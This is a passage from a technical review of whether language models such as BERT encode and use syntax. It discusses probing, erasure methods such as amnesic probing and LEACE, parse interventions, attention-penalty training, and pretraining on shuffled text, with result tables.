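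Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 probing studies and found that 85% reported recovering syntax from the model's vectors. They note that this share may be inflated because journals and conferences favour positive findings. Studies that compare layers most often find the strongest signal in the middle of the network, as Hewitt and Manning did. Probes succeed about equally often on all kinds of grammatical phenomena, although the models' own judgements of sentences are clearly better on some kinds than on others. Probe success is therefore not a good guide to how well a model knows a particular phenomenon.

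The most direct attempt to separate syntax from meaning in a current type of model is by Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a next-word model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 sentences together with "twins" that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, such as *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush*. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with one such pattern should cancel the meanings and leave what the sentences share. Averaging translations of a sentence into six languages should leave its meaning. If $X$ is a sentence's vector and $S$ the average for its pattern, then

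$$X-\frac{X\cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

is the sentence's vector without the part that points in the direction of $S$. The same formula removes the meaning average.

Acevedo and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's pattern and measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three nearest to the sentence.

| What was removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
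| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic average of another pattern | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Meaning average of another sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing information about either syntax or meaning leaves the other almost intact, which suggests that the model stores them largely apart. The separation was less clear on a second measure, based on which sentences are each other's nearest neighbours. Removing the meaning average barely changed the similarity between syntactic twins, but removing the syntactic average clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases. This asymmetry makes sense, because a reader who can't tell subject from object also loses part of the meaning.

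The experiment used only sentences of ten words or fewer, and the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the middle layers. Also, the same sequence of parts of speech can have different syntactic trees. *I ate the mango with a spoon* has the same sequence as *I liked the twist in the plot*, but the final phrase belongs to the verb in the first and to the noun in the second. However, when Acevedo and colleagues checked samples of their patterns by hand, most had a single structure.

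In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined whether probing scores bear on what a model can do with grammar. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models, most of them next-word models. The set included RoBERTa but not BERT. The probes were the structural probe, a variant that may only rotate and rescale the vectors, and a probe that identifies the word each word attaches to. The researchers then tested whether models with higher attachment scores also chose the grammatical sentence more often in BLiMP's minimal pairs.

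Probe scores were at best weakly related to BLiMP accuracy. For the structural probe, ten more points of UUAS went with 1.3 more points on BLiMP. This relation explained about 5% of the differences between models and was not statistically significant ($p=0.12$). The probe that recovers the direction of links showed no relation. Among individual grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like *himself* with what they refer to showed a significant correlation. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that one, because scores on a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words are in meaning, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which is unrelated to similarity in meaning.

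With only 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relation, and BLiMP doesn't measure syntax alone. The comparison of individual sentences is stronger evidence. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues identified the link that determines which sentence is right, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, whether the probe found that link agreed with whether the model chose the right sentence only 40 to 60% of the time. Unrelated outcomes would agree about that often if the probe and the model each succeeded about half the time.

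Either the probe finds information that the model doesn't use in its choice, or the model uses information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter the models' vectors, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

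## Does the model use the syntax it encodes?

To learn whether a model uses the syntactic information it encodes, researchers have to change its internals or its training and measure how its behaviour changes.

A model can use syntax in different ways. If *are* is masked in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, BERT may use the link between *keys* and the missing verb to predict the word. It may also use that link to judge grammar, by giving the sentence a higher probability than a version with *is*. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it may use the structure of the sentence to decide whether *The cabinet is on the table* follows from it. Only this last use bears directly on the third premise of the syntactic explanation, because a network could rely on syntax to fill in blanks and then stop relying on it once fine-tuning on labelled examples has given it an easier way to get the answers right.

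### Erasing a property from the vectors

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They took the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a word, removed the part that reveals some property, such as the word's part of speech, and passed the rest to the layer that predicts the word. If BERT uses the property, its predictions should get worse.

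To remove the property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it. The classifier's weights form a matrix $W$ with one row for each class, and its scores for a vector $h$ are $Wh$. The projection

$$P=I-W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W$$

deletes everything in $h$ that lies along the rows of $W$, so $WPh=0$ and the classifier has nothing left to go on. In a toy model with two-dimensional vectors, nouns might lie near (3, 2) and verbs near (−3, 2). A classifier would learn weights like (1, 0), and the projection would turn both vectors into (0, 2).

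Real vectors have 768 dimensions, and a new classifier can usually find fainter traces of the property in the directions that remain. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new classifiers on the projected vectors and projecting again until no linear classifier scored more than a point above always guessing the most common class. This is called iterative nullspace projection. Each round removes up to one direction per class, so erasing a property with many classes removes many dimensions.

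Losing that many dimensions would hurt any model, whatever they contained, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the model back the correct label as an extra 32-number vector and retrained the layer that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage.

They tested six properties on the smaller BERT. One was the dependency label, the type of link (such as subject or object) that attaches a word to another. The label doesn't identify the other word, so it gives only part of the dependency tree. The table gives the percentage of masked words that BERT predicted correctly. With nothing removed, the figure was 56.98% for the first three properties and 57.71% for the rest, which come from a different dataset.

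| Property (number of classes) | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Random directions removed | Property erased | Erased, then label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (41) | 820 | 71.19 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 675 | 78.32 | 24.69 | 6.01 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 240 | 84.40 | 54.55 | 33.28 | 66.49 |
| Type of name (19) | 95 | 90.68 | 56.88 | 48.39 | 60.35 |
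| Start of a phrase (2) | 35 | 85.53 | 57.46 | 56.89 | 60.97 |
| End of a phrase (2) | 52 | 83.21 | 57.27 | 56.19 | 60.80 |

The evidence that BERT uses coarse parts of speech is convincing. Removing the 240 directions that reveal them lowered its accuracy by 24 points, while removing 240 random directions lowered it by about two. A probe also finds phrase boundaries more than 80% of the time, but erasing them from the last layer hardly affects BERT's predictions. BERT may use them mainly in earlier layers, since erasing them from the middle layers did more harm.

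The result for dependency labels, the property closest to syntax, is uninformative on masked words. The procedure removed 820 directions from a vector with only 768 dimensions, which, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, took out all the information. The random control gave exactly the same score. On words that BERT could see, where it only has to reproduce the word, they removed 738 directions. Accuracy fell from 94.12 to 7.05, compared with 12.31 for random directions. Both versions of the model had only about 30 dimensions left and were nearly useless, so the five-point gap between them is weak evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

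Elazar and colleagues also measured how erasing the coarse part of speech affected BERT's accuracy on different kinds of masked words. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners (such as *the* and *a*), but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from *and* to *rotate*, or from *a* to *final*. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. Grammar largely determines where *and* or *the* can appear, whereas the choice of noun depends more on what the sentence is about, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if BERT had lost some grammar.

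The layer where a probe predicts a property best isn't always the layer where the model needs it most. For masked words, a probe predicts coarse parts of speech accurately only near the end of the network, but erasing this information did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12. When it was erased at layer 2, the later layers did not recover it, and probes on those layers scored between 33 and 42.

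### The re-run with gentler methods

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties, using the original method and two that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection takes a single direction for each class,

$$w_i=u_i-u_r$$

where $u_i$ is the average vector of the words in class $i$ and $u_r$ the average of all other words. It deletes all these directions in one step. LEACE also works in one step and comes with a proof that it removes all the information a linear classifier could use. Both methods remove 41 directions for dependency labels, 45 for fine parts of speech and 12 for coarse ones. The table shows accuracy on masked words, with each method followed by its own random control.

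| What was removed | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.98 | 56.98 | 56.98 |
| Property, original method | 16.96 | 13.94 | 33.29 |
| Random directions | 9.24 | 4.67 | 54.29 |
| Property, mean projection | 44.61 | 34.20 | 48.56 |
| Random directions | 56.70 | 56.69 | 56.87 |
| Property, LEACE | 48.20 | 37.60 | 50.44 |
| Random directions | 56.54 | 56.58 | 56.74 |

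With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine parts of speech. By the method's standard, this result gives no evidence that BERT uses either of them. For coarse parts of speech, targeted removal still did much more damage than random removal, as in the original study.

The number of directions probably explains the odd result. The original method removed 738 directions for dependency labels, but many of them overlapped, so the vectors lost only 425 independent dimensions. Random directions hardly overlap, so the control left about 30 of the 768 dimensions. For fine parts of speech, the method removed 900 directions, and the random control erased everything. The control scored 4.67, which matches the score in the original study when nothing remained and is presumably what BERT gets by predicting one common word every time. A fair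 control would have removed as many independent dimensions as the targeted method did.

The gentler methods show more clearly that BERT uses syntactic information to predict masked words. Erasing dependency labels lowered BERT's score by 12 points with mean projection and 9 with LEACE, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Erasing fine part-of-speech tags lowered it by 23 and 19 points, respectively. These tags separate *is* from *are* and singular nouns from plural ones, which may be why they matter more than the coarse tags. However, the effect of erasing dependency labels is at most a quarter of the 52 points in the original study.

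Several weaknesses remain. The figures come from a single run. All three methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, and they may also remove information correlated with the property. For example, subjects refer to people more often than objects do, so a direction that separates the two may also encode some of a word's meaning. The new random control is rather lenient, because 41 random directions out of 768 are unlikely to contain much that the model needs. A stricter control would erase an equally well-encoded property unrelated to grammar.

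*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) shows how much the choice of control matters. For each of five properties, the researchers found the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that were most important for recovering it and switched them off. GPT-2's next-word loss was 3.42 with all its heads and 6.94 without 96 random ones. It was 7.17 without the heads for phrase types and 7.64 without those for name types. Nearly all the damage in the phrase test therefore came from losing two-thirds of the heads, and removing the phrase heads rather than random ones added only 0.23.

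### Changing the parse instead of erasing it

Some sentences have two valid trees, which allows a more exact test. In *The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall*, the masked word can be *was* or *were*. With *were*, the man saw that the girl and the dog were both tall. With *was*, the man saw the girl, and only the dog was tall. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) changed BERT's vectors to encode one of these trees, then measured which verb BERT gave the higher probability.

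To do this, they trained a probe $p$ to predict the tree from the vectors $z$, much as Hewitt and Manning did. They then held the probe fixed and adjusted the vectors in small steps that reduced the probe's error on the desired tree $s'$:

$$z'\leftarrow z'-\eta\,\nabla_{z'}L\big(p(z'),s'\big)$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error and $\eta$ is the size of each step. BERT's remaining layers then processed the altered vectors. With a probe that predicts distances in the tree, altering the vectors towards the tree in which two creatures are tall made plural verbs more likely, and altering them towards the other tree made plural verbs less likely.

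This is better evidence than erasure in one respect. Accidental damage to the vectors would lower accuracy, but there is no reason to expect it to push the verb towards the plural for one tree and the singular for the other. Each sentence also contains the same words under both trees, so co-occurrence can't produce the difference. However, the 243 test sentences of this type came from a few templates.

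A null result is harder to interpret because a model may store the same information twice. If the probe learns to read one copy while the model uses the other, changing the first copy will have no effect. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs of such duplication. They estimated how much information each half of BERT's 768-number vector for a word contains about the word's depth in the syntax tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the two together only 2.7.

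They remedied this by hiding a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn to read every copy. Probes trained this way had a larger effect on BERT's predictions. For example, a probe that predicts depth had almost no effect on the verb BERT predicted when trained normally, but a clear effect when trained this way.

### Training a model without syntactic attention

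All these experiments alter a model after training. They can show that the model relies on something, but it might have learned to do without that thing if it had never been available. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and colleagues changed BERT's training to test whether a model needs heads that attend to grammatically linked words in order to learn grammar.

First they trained BERT in the ordinary way on books and Wikipedia, from three sets of random starting weights, and saved copies of the model along the way. For each copy they found the best attention head for each grammatical relation and computed the share of links these heads recovered together (the UAS). The UAS stayed low at first and then jumped within a short window. The masked-prediction loss fell steeply at about the same time, between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and so did the errors on most GLUE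 tasks after fine-tuning. The BLiMP score, which measures how well the model tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, rose abruptly only after the UAS jumped, while the loss was still falling.

One event can precede another without causing it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained more models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

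$$\gamma(x_i,x_j)=\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}+\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}$$

$D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $x_i$, according to an automatic parser, and $\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. For each grammatical link, $\gamma$ adds the largest weight that any head gives it in one direction to the largest in the other. Training penalizes this attention when $\lambda$ is positive, so the model learns to avoid it, and rewards it when $\lambda$ is negative.

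Suppose the strongest weights between *chopped* and *onion* are 0.45 and 0.30. The link then has a $\gamma$ of 0.75, and with $\lambda=0.001$, the value used to suppress syntactic attention early in training, it adds only 0.00075 to the loss. But the models read passages of 512 tokens, which might contain 400 links. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 2 per link, the penalty for a passage can reach about 0.8, which is substantial next to a prediction loss of around 2.

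The table shows each model's results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE and BLiMP scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower loss is better.

| Attention to grammatically linked words | Masked-prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

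Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the sudden rise in the BLiMP score and left it seven points lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for the model's grammatical abilities. The suppressed model still scored 0.67, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing and somewhat above the 0.61 that Warstadt and colleagues reported for a model based on counts of short word sequences, so it still had some grammatical ability.

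The experiment also allows an order-of-magnitude estimate of how much of the pretraining gain on GLUE depends on such attention. Suppressing it lowered the score by five points. Alajrami and Aletras found a 23-point gap between a model pretrained on masked words and one pretrained on random targets. If the pretraining gain is about as large here, five points is about a fifth of it. The estimate is imprecise because the suppressed model retained some syntax and may have lost other things.

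### What else the penalty changed

About half of the grammatical links in English newspaper sentences join neighbouring words, so penalising attention between linked words also penalises attention between nearby words. A model that can't attend strongly to nearby words will do worse on many things besides syntax.

Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happened. The nearest words receive most of the attention in the ordinary model but not in the suppressed model, where a word's position is also a weaker predictor of how much attention it gets. Unlike the ordinary model, the suppressed model got better at predicting masked words from long stretches of text before it got better at predicting them from short ones. Chen and colleagues describe this as an alternative strategy based on distant words and their meaning, and compare the model to a bag-of-words model, which ignores word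 order.

They recognise that their penalty may affect something closely related to syntactic attention, but point out that the rise in BLiMP followed the jump in syntactic attention even when they delayed the jump by temporarily suppressing that attention. However, lifting the penalty also frees attention to neighbouring words at the same moment, so the timing can't separate the effect of syntactic attention from that of attention to neighbours. They didn't test a penalty on attention to neighbours that have no grammatical link, which would be a useful control.

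The models with promoted attention scored the same as the ordinary model on BLiMP but 15 points lower on GLUE. Compared with the suppressed models, they scored seven points higher on BLiMP and ten points lower on GLUE. The extra term that pushed attention towards grammatical links must have harmed something that GLUE requires and BLiMP doesn't measure.

In all four rows of the table, GLUE instead falls as the masked-prediction loss rises. From the ordinary to the promoted models, the loss rises by 0.62 and GLUE falls by 15 points. At that rate, the 0.25 increase in loss under suppression would lower GLUE by six points, and it actually fell by five. With so few models this is only suggestive, but one would expect any change that raised the loss as much as suppression did to lower GLUE by about as much. Part of the increase in loss under suppression may still come from the model knowing less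 syntax.

Natural variation among models doesn't support a strong link either. Chen and colleagues examined 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained from different random starting weights. Models whose heads followed grammar more closely did no better on BLiMP or on masked prediction. But the differences between these models may have been too small to reveal a relation. The penalty experiment is a stronger test because it changes attention much more.

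Chen and colleagues got their best model by suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps and then removing the penalty. They suggest that attention heads that follow grammar are an easy solution, and that a model that adopts it too soon neglects other useful patterns. The advantage was small, and it was no longer significant when they trained the models for longer. Without syntactic attention, the loss has its own sudden drop after about 6,000 steps, and models released from the penalty around that point were the worst on every measure. When the suppression lasted even longer, syntactic attention never rose sharply as it usually does.

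### Heads that link a question word to its gap

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, connect individual heads with grammatical judgements without retraining the models. They studied next-word models from two families, Pythia and Gemma 3, so their results apply to BERT only by analogy.

In *The man knows who the teacher liked*, the word *who* is the object of *liked*, so the sentence can end there. Linguists say that *who* fills a gap after the verb. *The man knows that the teacher liked* has no such filler, so it needs an object such as *her* at the end. Kumon and Yanaka built pairs like this for seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences such as *It was the man that the boss scared*.

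They then used a technique called activation patching. It runs the model on both sentences of a pair and stores what each component produces. Then it runs one sentence again but replaces the output of a single component with the stored output from the other sentence. If the model's prediction moves towards the other sentence's ending, that component carries the relevant information. Let $b$ be the sentence with *who* and $s$ the one with *that*, with endings $y_b$ (a full stop) and $y_s$ (*her*). For these constructions the score amounts to

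$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{patched}}(y_s\mid b,s)}{p_{\text{patched}}(y_b\mid b,s)}\right)$$

If the model assigns the full stop six times the probability of *her* before the change, and *her* three times the probability of the full stop after it, the score is $\log 18$, or about 2.9. A component that makes no difference scores 0.

In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, three attention heads in the middle layers had high scores for all seven constructions. They didn't have this role in a control task about capital cities, where the distance between the relevant words was similar. The pattern was the same in twenty sentences from real text. The models had no shared mechanism of this kind for words like *any* and *ever*, which need a negation, a question or something similar earlier in the sentence. Kumon and Yanaka suggest this is because the rules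 for *any* depend on meaning as well as syntax.

Next they multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Scores rose on most sets of pairs with question words and gaps, except where they were already near the maximum. Scores on subject-verb agreement improved only where other words came between the subject and the verb, as in the keys sentence. Scores also rose noticeably on binding, quantifiers, words like *any*, sentences with one clause nested inside another, and island effects, which are limits on where a gap can appear. Kumon and Yanaka take this to mean that the heads may help the model track sentence structure in general, not only link question words to gaps. The subject-verb agreement results fit that interpretation well, but the gain on quantifiers fits it less well because those pairs test meaning.

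### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Even if BERT uses syntax to predict words, it may lose that syntax when it learns a task. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, the question-answering test SQuAD and, for comparison, dependency parsing. They repeated the edge probing of Tenney and colleagues, in which a probe labels the relation between marked words. The table gives the F1 score before fine-tuning and the change after it. The last column shows how much lower the score is for a BERT with random weights.

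| Probe | Before | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Type of dependency link | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −18.19 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
| Relation such as cause and effect | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

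Scores vary by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so most of the changes after fine-tuning on MNLI are within the noise. The largest change, a loss of 2.18 points on types of phrase, is about a sixth of the gap to a model with random weights. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe also showed small losses, which were clearest in the last layer. Fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD mainly changed the top layers, while fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from about layer 5 upwards.

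Other studies found that the effect depends on the task. Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, tracked the syntax trees encoded in BERT as it was fine-tuned on six tasks. BERT lost some of this information when it learned to tag parts of speech, gained some when it learned to parse, and kept it when it learned tasks about meaning. Learning a grammatical task like tagging need not preserve syntax trees, because a tagger needs a label for each word and can do without the links between words.

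Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, showed that a change in a probe's score need not reflect a change in the model's knowledge. One of their probes detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. After they fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, the grammar task, this probe's accuracy in the upper layers rose by 4.73 points when it read only the classification symbol's vector, but by 1.45 points when it read the average of all the word vectors. The word vectors already contained most of the information before fine-tuning, and training on CoLA apparently moved it to the one vector that the task uses.

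Fine-tuning on film reviews (SST-2) lowered accuracy on the swapped-words probe. BERT lost 4.63 points when the probe used the classification symbol and 3.24 when it used the average, and RoBERTa lost 7.22 and 4.87. Whether a review is positive depends little on the exact order of its words, so the task doesn't require a model to preserve that information in its upper layers.

*Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) reports a more extreme case, in which BERT models continued their training on scrambled text. Their scores on a structural probe fell steadily but stayed above the score for word vectors without context. BERT can therefore lose much of its syntactic knowledge when word order doesn't help with its training task. Training on MNLI or SQuAD gives it little opportunity to do so, because the training is brief and uses ordinary sentences.

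### Does the fine-tuned model use what is left?

Merchant and colleagues point out that the model may never use the surviving syntax in its final predictions. Of the work described here, only the experiments with altered trees test this directly. In 2021 Tucker and colleagues found that altering the trees had no effect on a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering, but their 2022 study did find an effect. They gave the model questions such as *I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?* and altered the vectors to favour one tree or the other. When they used probes that had learned to read every copy of the syntactic information, the model's answers moved in the expected direction. The effect was smaller for sentences such as *The girl saw the boy with the telescope*.

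The researchers also used the method to improve the model's answers. In one set of 288 questions, someone sees *the keys by the cabinet which was green*, or the same phrase with *were*, and the model has to name the green thing. Only the verb shows whether the answer is the cabinet (*was*) or the keys (*were*). When the researchers adjusted the vectors at layer 4 to fit the correct tree, the model's score went up. So a BERT fine-tuned for question answering can use information about the tree, but does not always have enough of it.

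Altering the vectors had little effect on MNLI, the task with the second-largest pretraining gain in Sinha and colleagues' figures. The test used pairs such as *The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green* and *The keys are green*, where the answer depends on what *which* refers to. The fine-tuned model always answered that the second sentence follows from the first, and no alteration moved its probabilities by more than one percentage point. The results were the same for a model also trained on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that only look for shared words.

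Some of these null results are less informative than they look. A model that is almost certain of its answer may not change it even if it takes some account of the tree. On 486 prompts from HANS, the model that had trained on HANS scored 99%, so correct trees could hardly have improved it. The model trained only on MNLI scored 50% on those prompts because it again answered "follows" every time. For example, it accepted *The actor danced* as a consequence of *The doctor near the actor danced*. Correct trees could have helped this model a great deal, but they made no significant difference. This is fairly good evidence that it did not use the tree on these sentences, although it reached 86% on MNLI's own test set.

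Kumon and Yanaka found a small effect on HANS in a different kind of model. They gave an instruction-following version of Gemma 3 a few worked examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning it on the task, and amplified the heads that link question words to their gaps. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9%, and weakening the heads lowered it to 51.6%. Both changes are in the direction the syntactic explanation predicts, but even 54.9% is only a few points above what a model would score by giving the same answer to every pair.

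## Pretraining on text with its word order destroyed

Sinha and colleagues tested the syntactic explanation by pretraining models on sentences with their words in random order. If syntax accounts for most of the pretraining gain, these models should lose most of that gain.

### The shuffled models and their controls

All the models had the RoBERTa-base design, and the pretrained ones all went through the same number of updates on the same amount of text. One was pretrained on unshuffled books and Wikipedia, and another on a version in which every word had moved to a new position in its sentence. For example, *All species of "Datura" are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers* became *seeds and species of poisonous, "Datura" their are All flowers. especially*. No word leaves its sentence, so a model can still learn which words occur together. Some word order also survives by chance,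 such as *seeds and* and *species of* in this example.

Three more models train on text shuffled in a way that keeps runs of two, three or four words whole. A program picks runs at random until no more fit, treats each run as a single word, and then shuffles. With runs of four, the example sentence still contains *species of "Datura" are* and *especially their seeds and*.

Sinha and colleagues also trained or set up three controls:

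- The frequency-only model read text of the same size in which a program had drawn each word at random, according to how common it is. Such text has no sentences, so it carries almost no information about which words occur together.
- The model without position vectors read ordinary text but had no information about where each word stood in it.
- The random-weights model had no pretraining.

They then fine-tuned all the models on unshuffled examples. Besides GLUE, they used PAWS, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its designers made many of the pairs by swapping words, so sentences with different meanings often contain nearly the same words. Sinha and colleagues expected the models pretrained on shuffled text to struggle with it. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

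| Task | Natural order | Runs of four shuffled | Single words shuffled | No position vectors | Frequency only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.45 | 91.65 | 89.05 | 77.59 | 66.94 | 62.17 |
| MNLI | 86.08 | 83.79 | 82.64 | 63.35 | 71.93 | 65.70 |
| QQP | 91.25 | 91.39 | 91.01 | 87.78 | 85.57 | 81.53 |
| RTE | 73.62 | 70.94 | 68.48 | 54.78 | 53.70 | 52.97 |
| MRPC | 89.09 | 86.90 | 86.06 | 72.78 | 70.57 | 70.32 |
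| SST-2 | 93.75 | 92.46 | 90.41 | 83.21 | 83.17 | 82.00 |
| PAWS | 94.49 | 94.26 | 89.69 | 57.22 | 58.59 | 56.62 |

Shuffling single words in the pretraining text lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, and shuffling runs of four words lowered them by 1.3. Even on PAWS, the model pretrained on shuffled single words scored within five points of the model pretrained on ordinary text. The frequency-only model scored 18 points below the ordinary-text model on average. If syntax explained most of the pretraining gain, removing it would lower scores by more than 15 points on QNLI and more than 10 on MNLI, but shuffling single words lowered them by 3.4 on each.

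Scores on CoLA, the grammar task, varied too much to support a conclusion here. The model trained on natural text scored 52, with a standard deviation of 21 between runs. The model trained on text with its four-word sequences reordered scored 35, with a standard deviation of 32. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the single-word shuffle with different random choices, the score rose from 31 to 50.

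### The share of the gain that survives

Raw losses are hard to compare because the pretraining gain itself differs by task. A loss of three points matters more if pretraining adds ten points than if it adds thirty. The share of the gain that a shuffled model keeps is

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{shuffled}-\text{frequency only}}{\text{natural}-\text{frequency only}}$$

On QNLI this is (89.05 − 66.94) / (92.45 − 66.94), or about 87%. The frequency-only model is the floor because it went through masked pretraining without seeing a sentence, so the formula excludes whatever a network gains just from learning how common words are. With the random-weights model as the floor, the formula gives the share of the whole pretraining gain as defined earlier. The table uses the scores for shuffled single words.

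| Task | Points lost | Share kept, frequency-only floor (%) | Share kept, random-weights floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.24 | 96 | 98 |
| QNLI | 3.40 | 87 | 89 |
| PAWS | 4.80 | 87 | 87 |
| MRPC | 3.03 | 84 | 84 |
| MNLI | 3.44 | 76 | 83 |
| RTE | 5.14 | 74 | 75 |
| SST-2 | 3.34 | 68 | 72 |

The choice of floor matters most on MNLI, where the frequency-only model beat random weights by six points. The shares are also imprecise. The frequency-only score on QNLI has a standard deviation of nine points, and shifting it by one standard deviation either way gives a share between 79% and 90%. RTE scores vary by about three points between runs, which is more than half of the measured loss. Still, every share in the table is above two thirds.

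Most of the gain that the shuffled models keep comes from information about which words occur in the same sentence, and much less comes from information about which words occur in the same passage. Sinha and colleagues also trained a model on text whose words they had shuffled across passages of up to 512 tokens, which mixed neighbouring sentences together. This model kept 71% of the pretraining gain on QNLI, but only 40% on MNLI and 12% on RTE.

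### Learning word order during fine-tuning

A model pretrained on shuffled text could do well because the tasks don't need word order, or because it learns the order it needs from the fine-tuning examples, which are ordinary sentences. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by shuffling the fine-tuning examples too, while testing on ordinary sentences. The table shows accuracy for the four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning text.

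| Ordinary word order in | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 86.08 | 92.45 | 73.62 | 94.49 |
| Pretraining only | 82.99 | 89.32 | 57.90 | 72.03 |
| Fine-tuning only | 82.64 | 89.05 | 68.48 | 89.69 |
| Neither | 79.87 | 87.81 | 65.65 | 73.34 |

Both explanations are partly right. On QNLI, a model that never saw ordinary word order in training scored less than five points below one that always did, so the task hardly needs word order. PAWS does need it, but the model can learn it from the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences raised the PAWS score of the model pretrained on shuffled text by 16 points, and pretraining on ordinary text added only five more.

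On MNLI, by contrast, pretraining on text in its normal order added about three points whether or not the fine-tuning sentences were also in order. The gains from word order in pretraining and in fine-tuning are nearly additive, so on this task the model seems to learn something about word order in pretraining that fine-tuning on 393,000 labelled examples doesn't replace.

On RTE, the model pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on shuffled text did worse than the model trained only on shuffled text. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on ordinary text represents shuffled sentences very differently from ordinary ones, so what it learns from shuffled examples doesn't carry over. This matters for the main result too, because models pretrained on shuffled text face the reverse mismatch when they are first given ordinary sentences.

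Fine-tuning can only teach word order if there are enough examples. To see how much pretraining on ordinary text helps when examples are few, Sinha and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to send a task's labels using each model, as Voita and Titov did for probes. The model trained on ordinary text needed the fewest bits on every task, and its lead was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. On PAWS, the lead was largest with few examples and shrank as their number grew towards 10,000.

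So the shares in the earlier table would probably be lower for a task with only a few hundred labelled examples. The GLUE scores don't show this pattern clearly, though. The shuffled model kept a slightly smaller share on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples, than on RTE, which has 2,500.

### Probes and agreement tests give different answers

If the models pretrained on shuffled text had learned ordinary syntax anyway, their good scores would not be evidence against the syntactic explanation. Sinha and colleagues checked for this by training probes on the models' vectors and by testing whether the models, without further training, preferred grammatical sentences.

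| Test | Natural order | Runs of four shuffled | Single words shuffled | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
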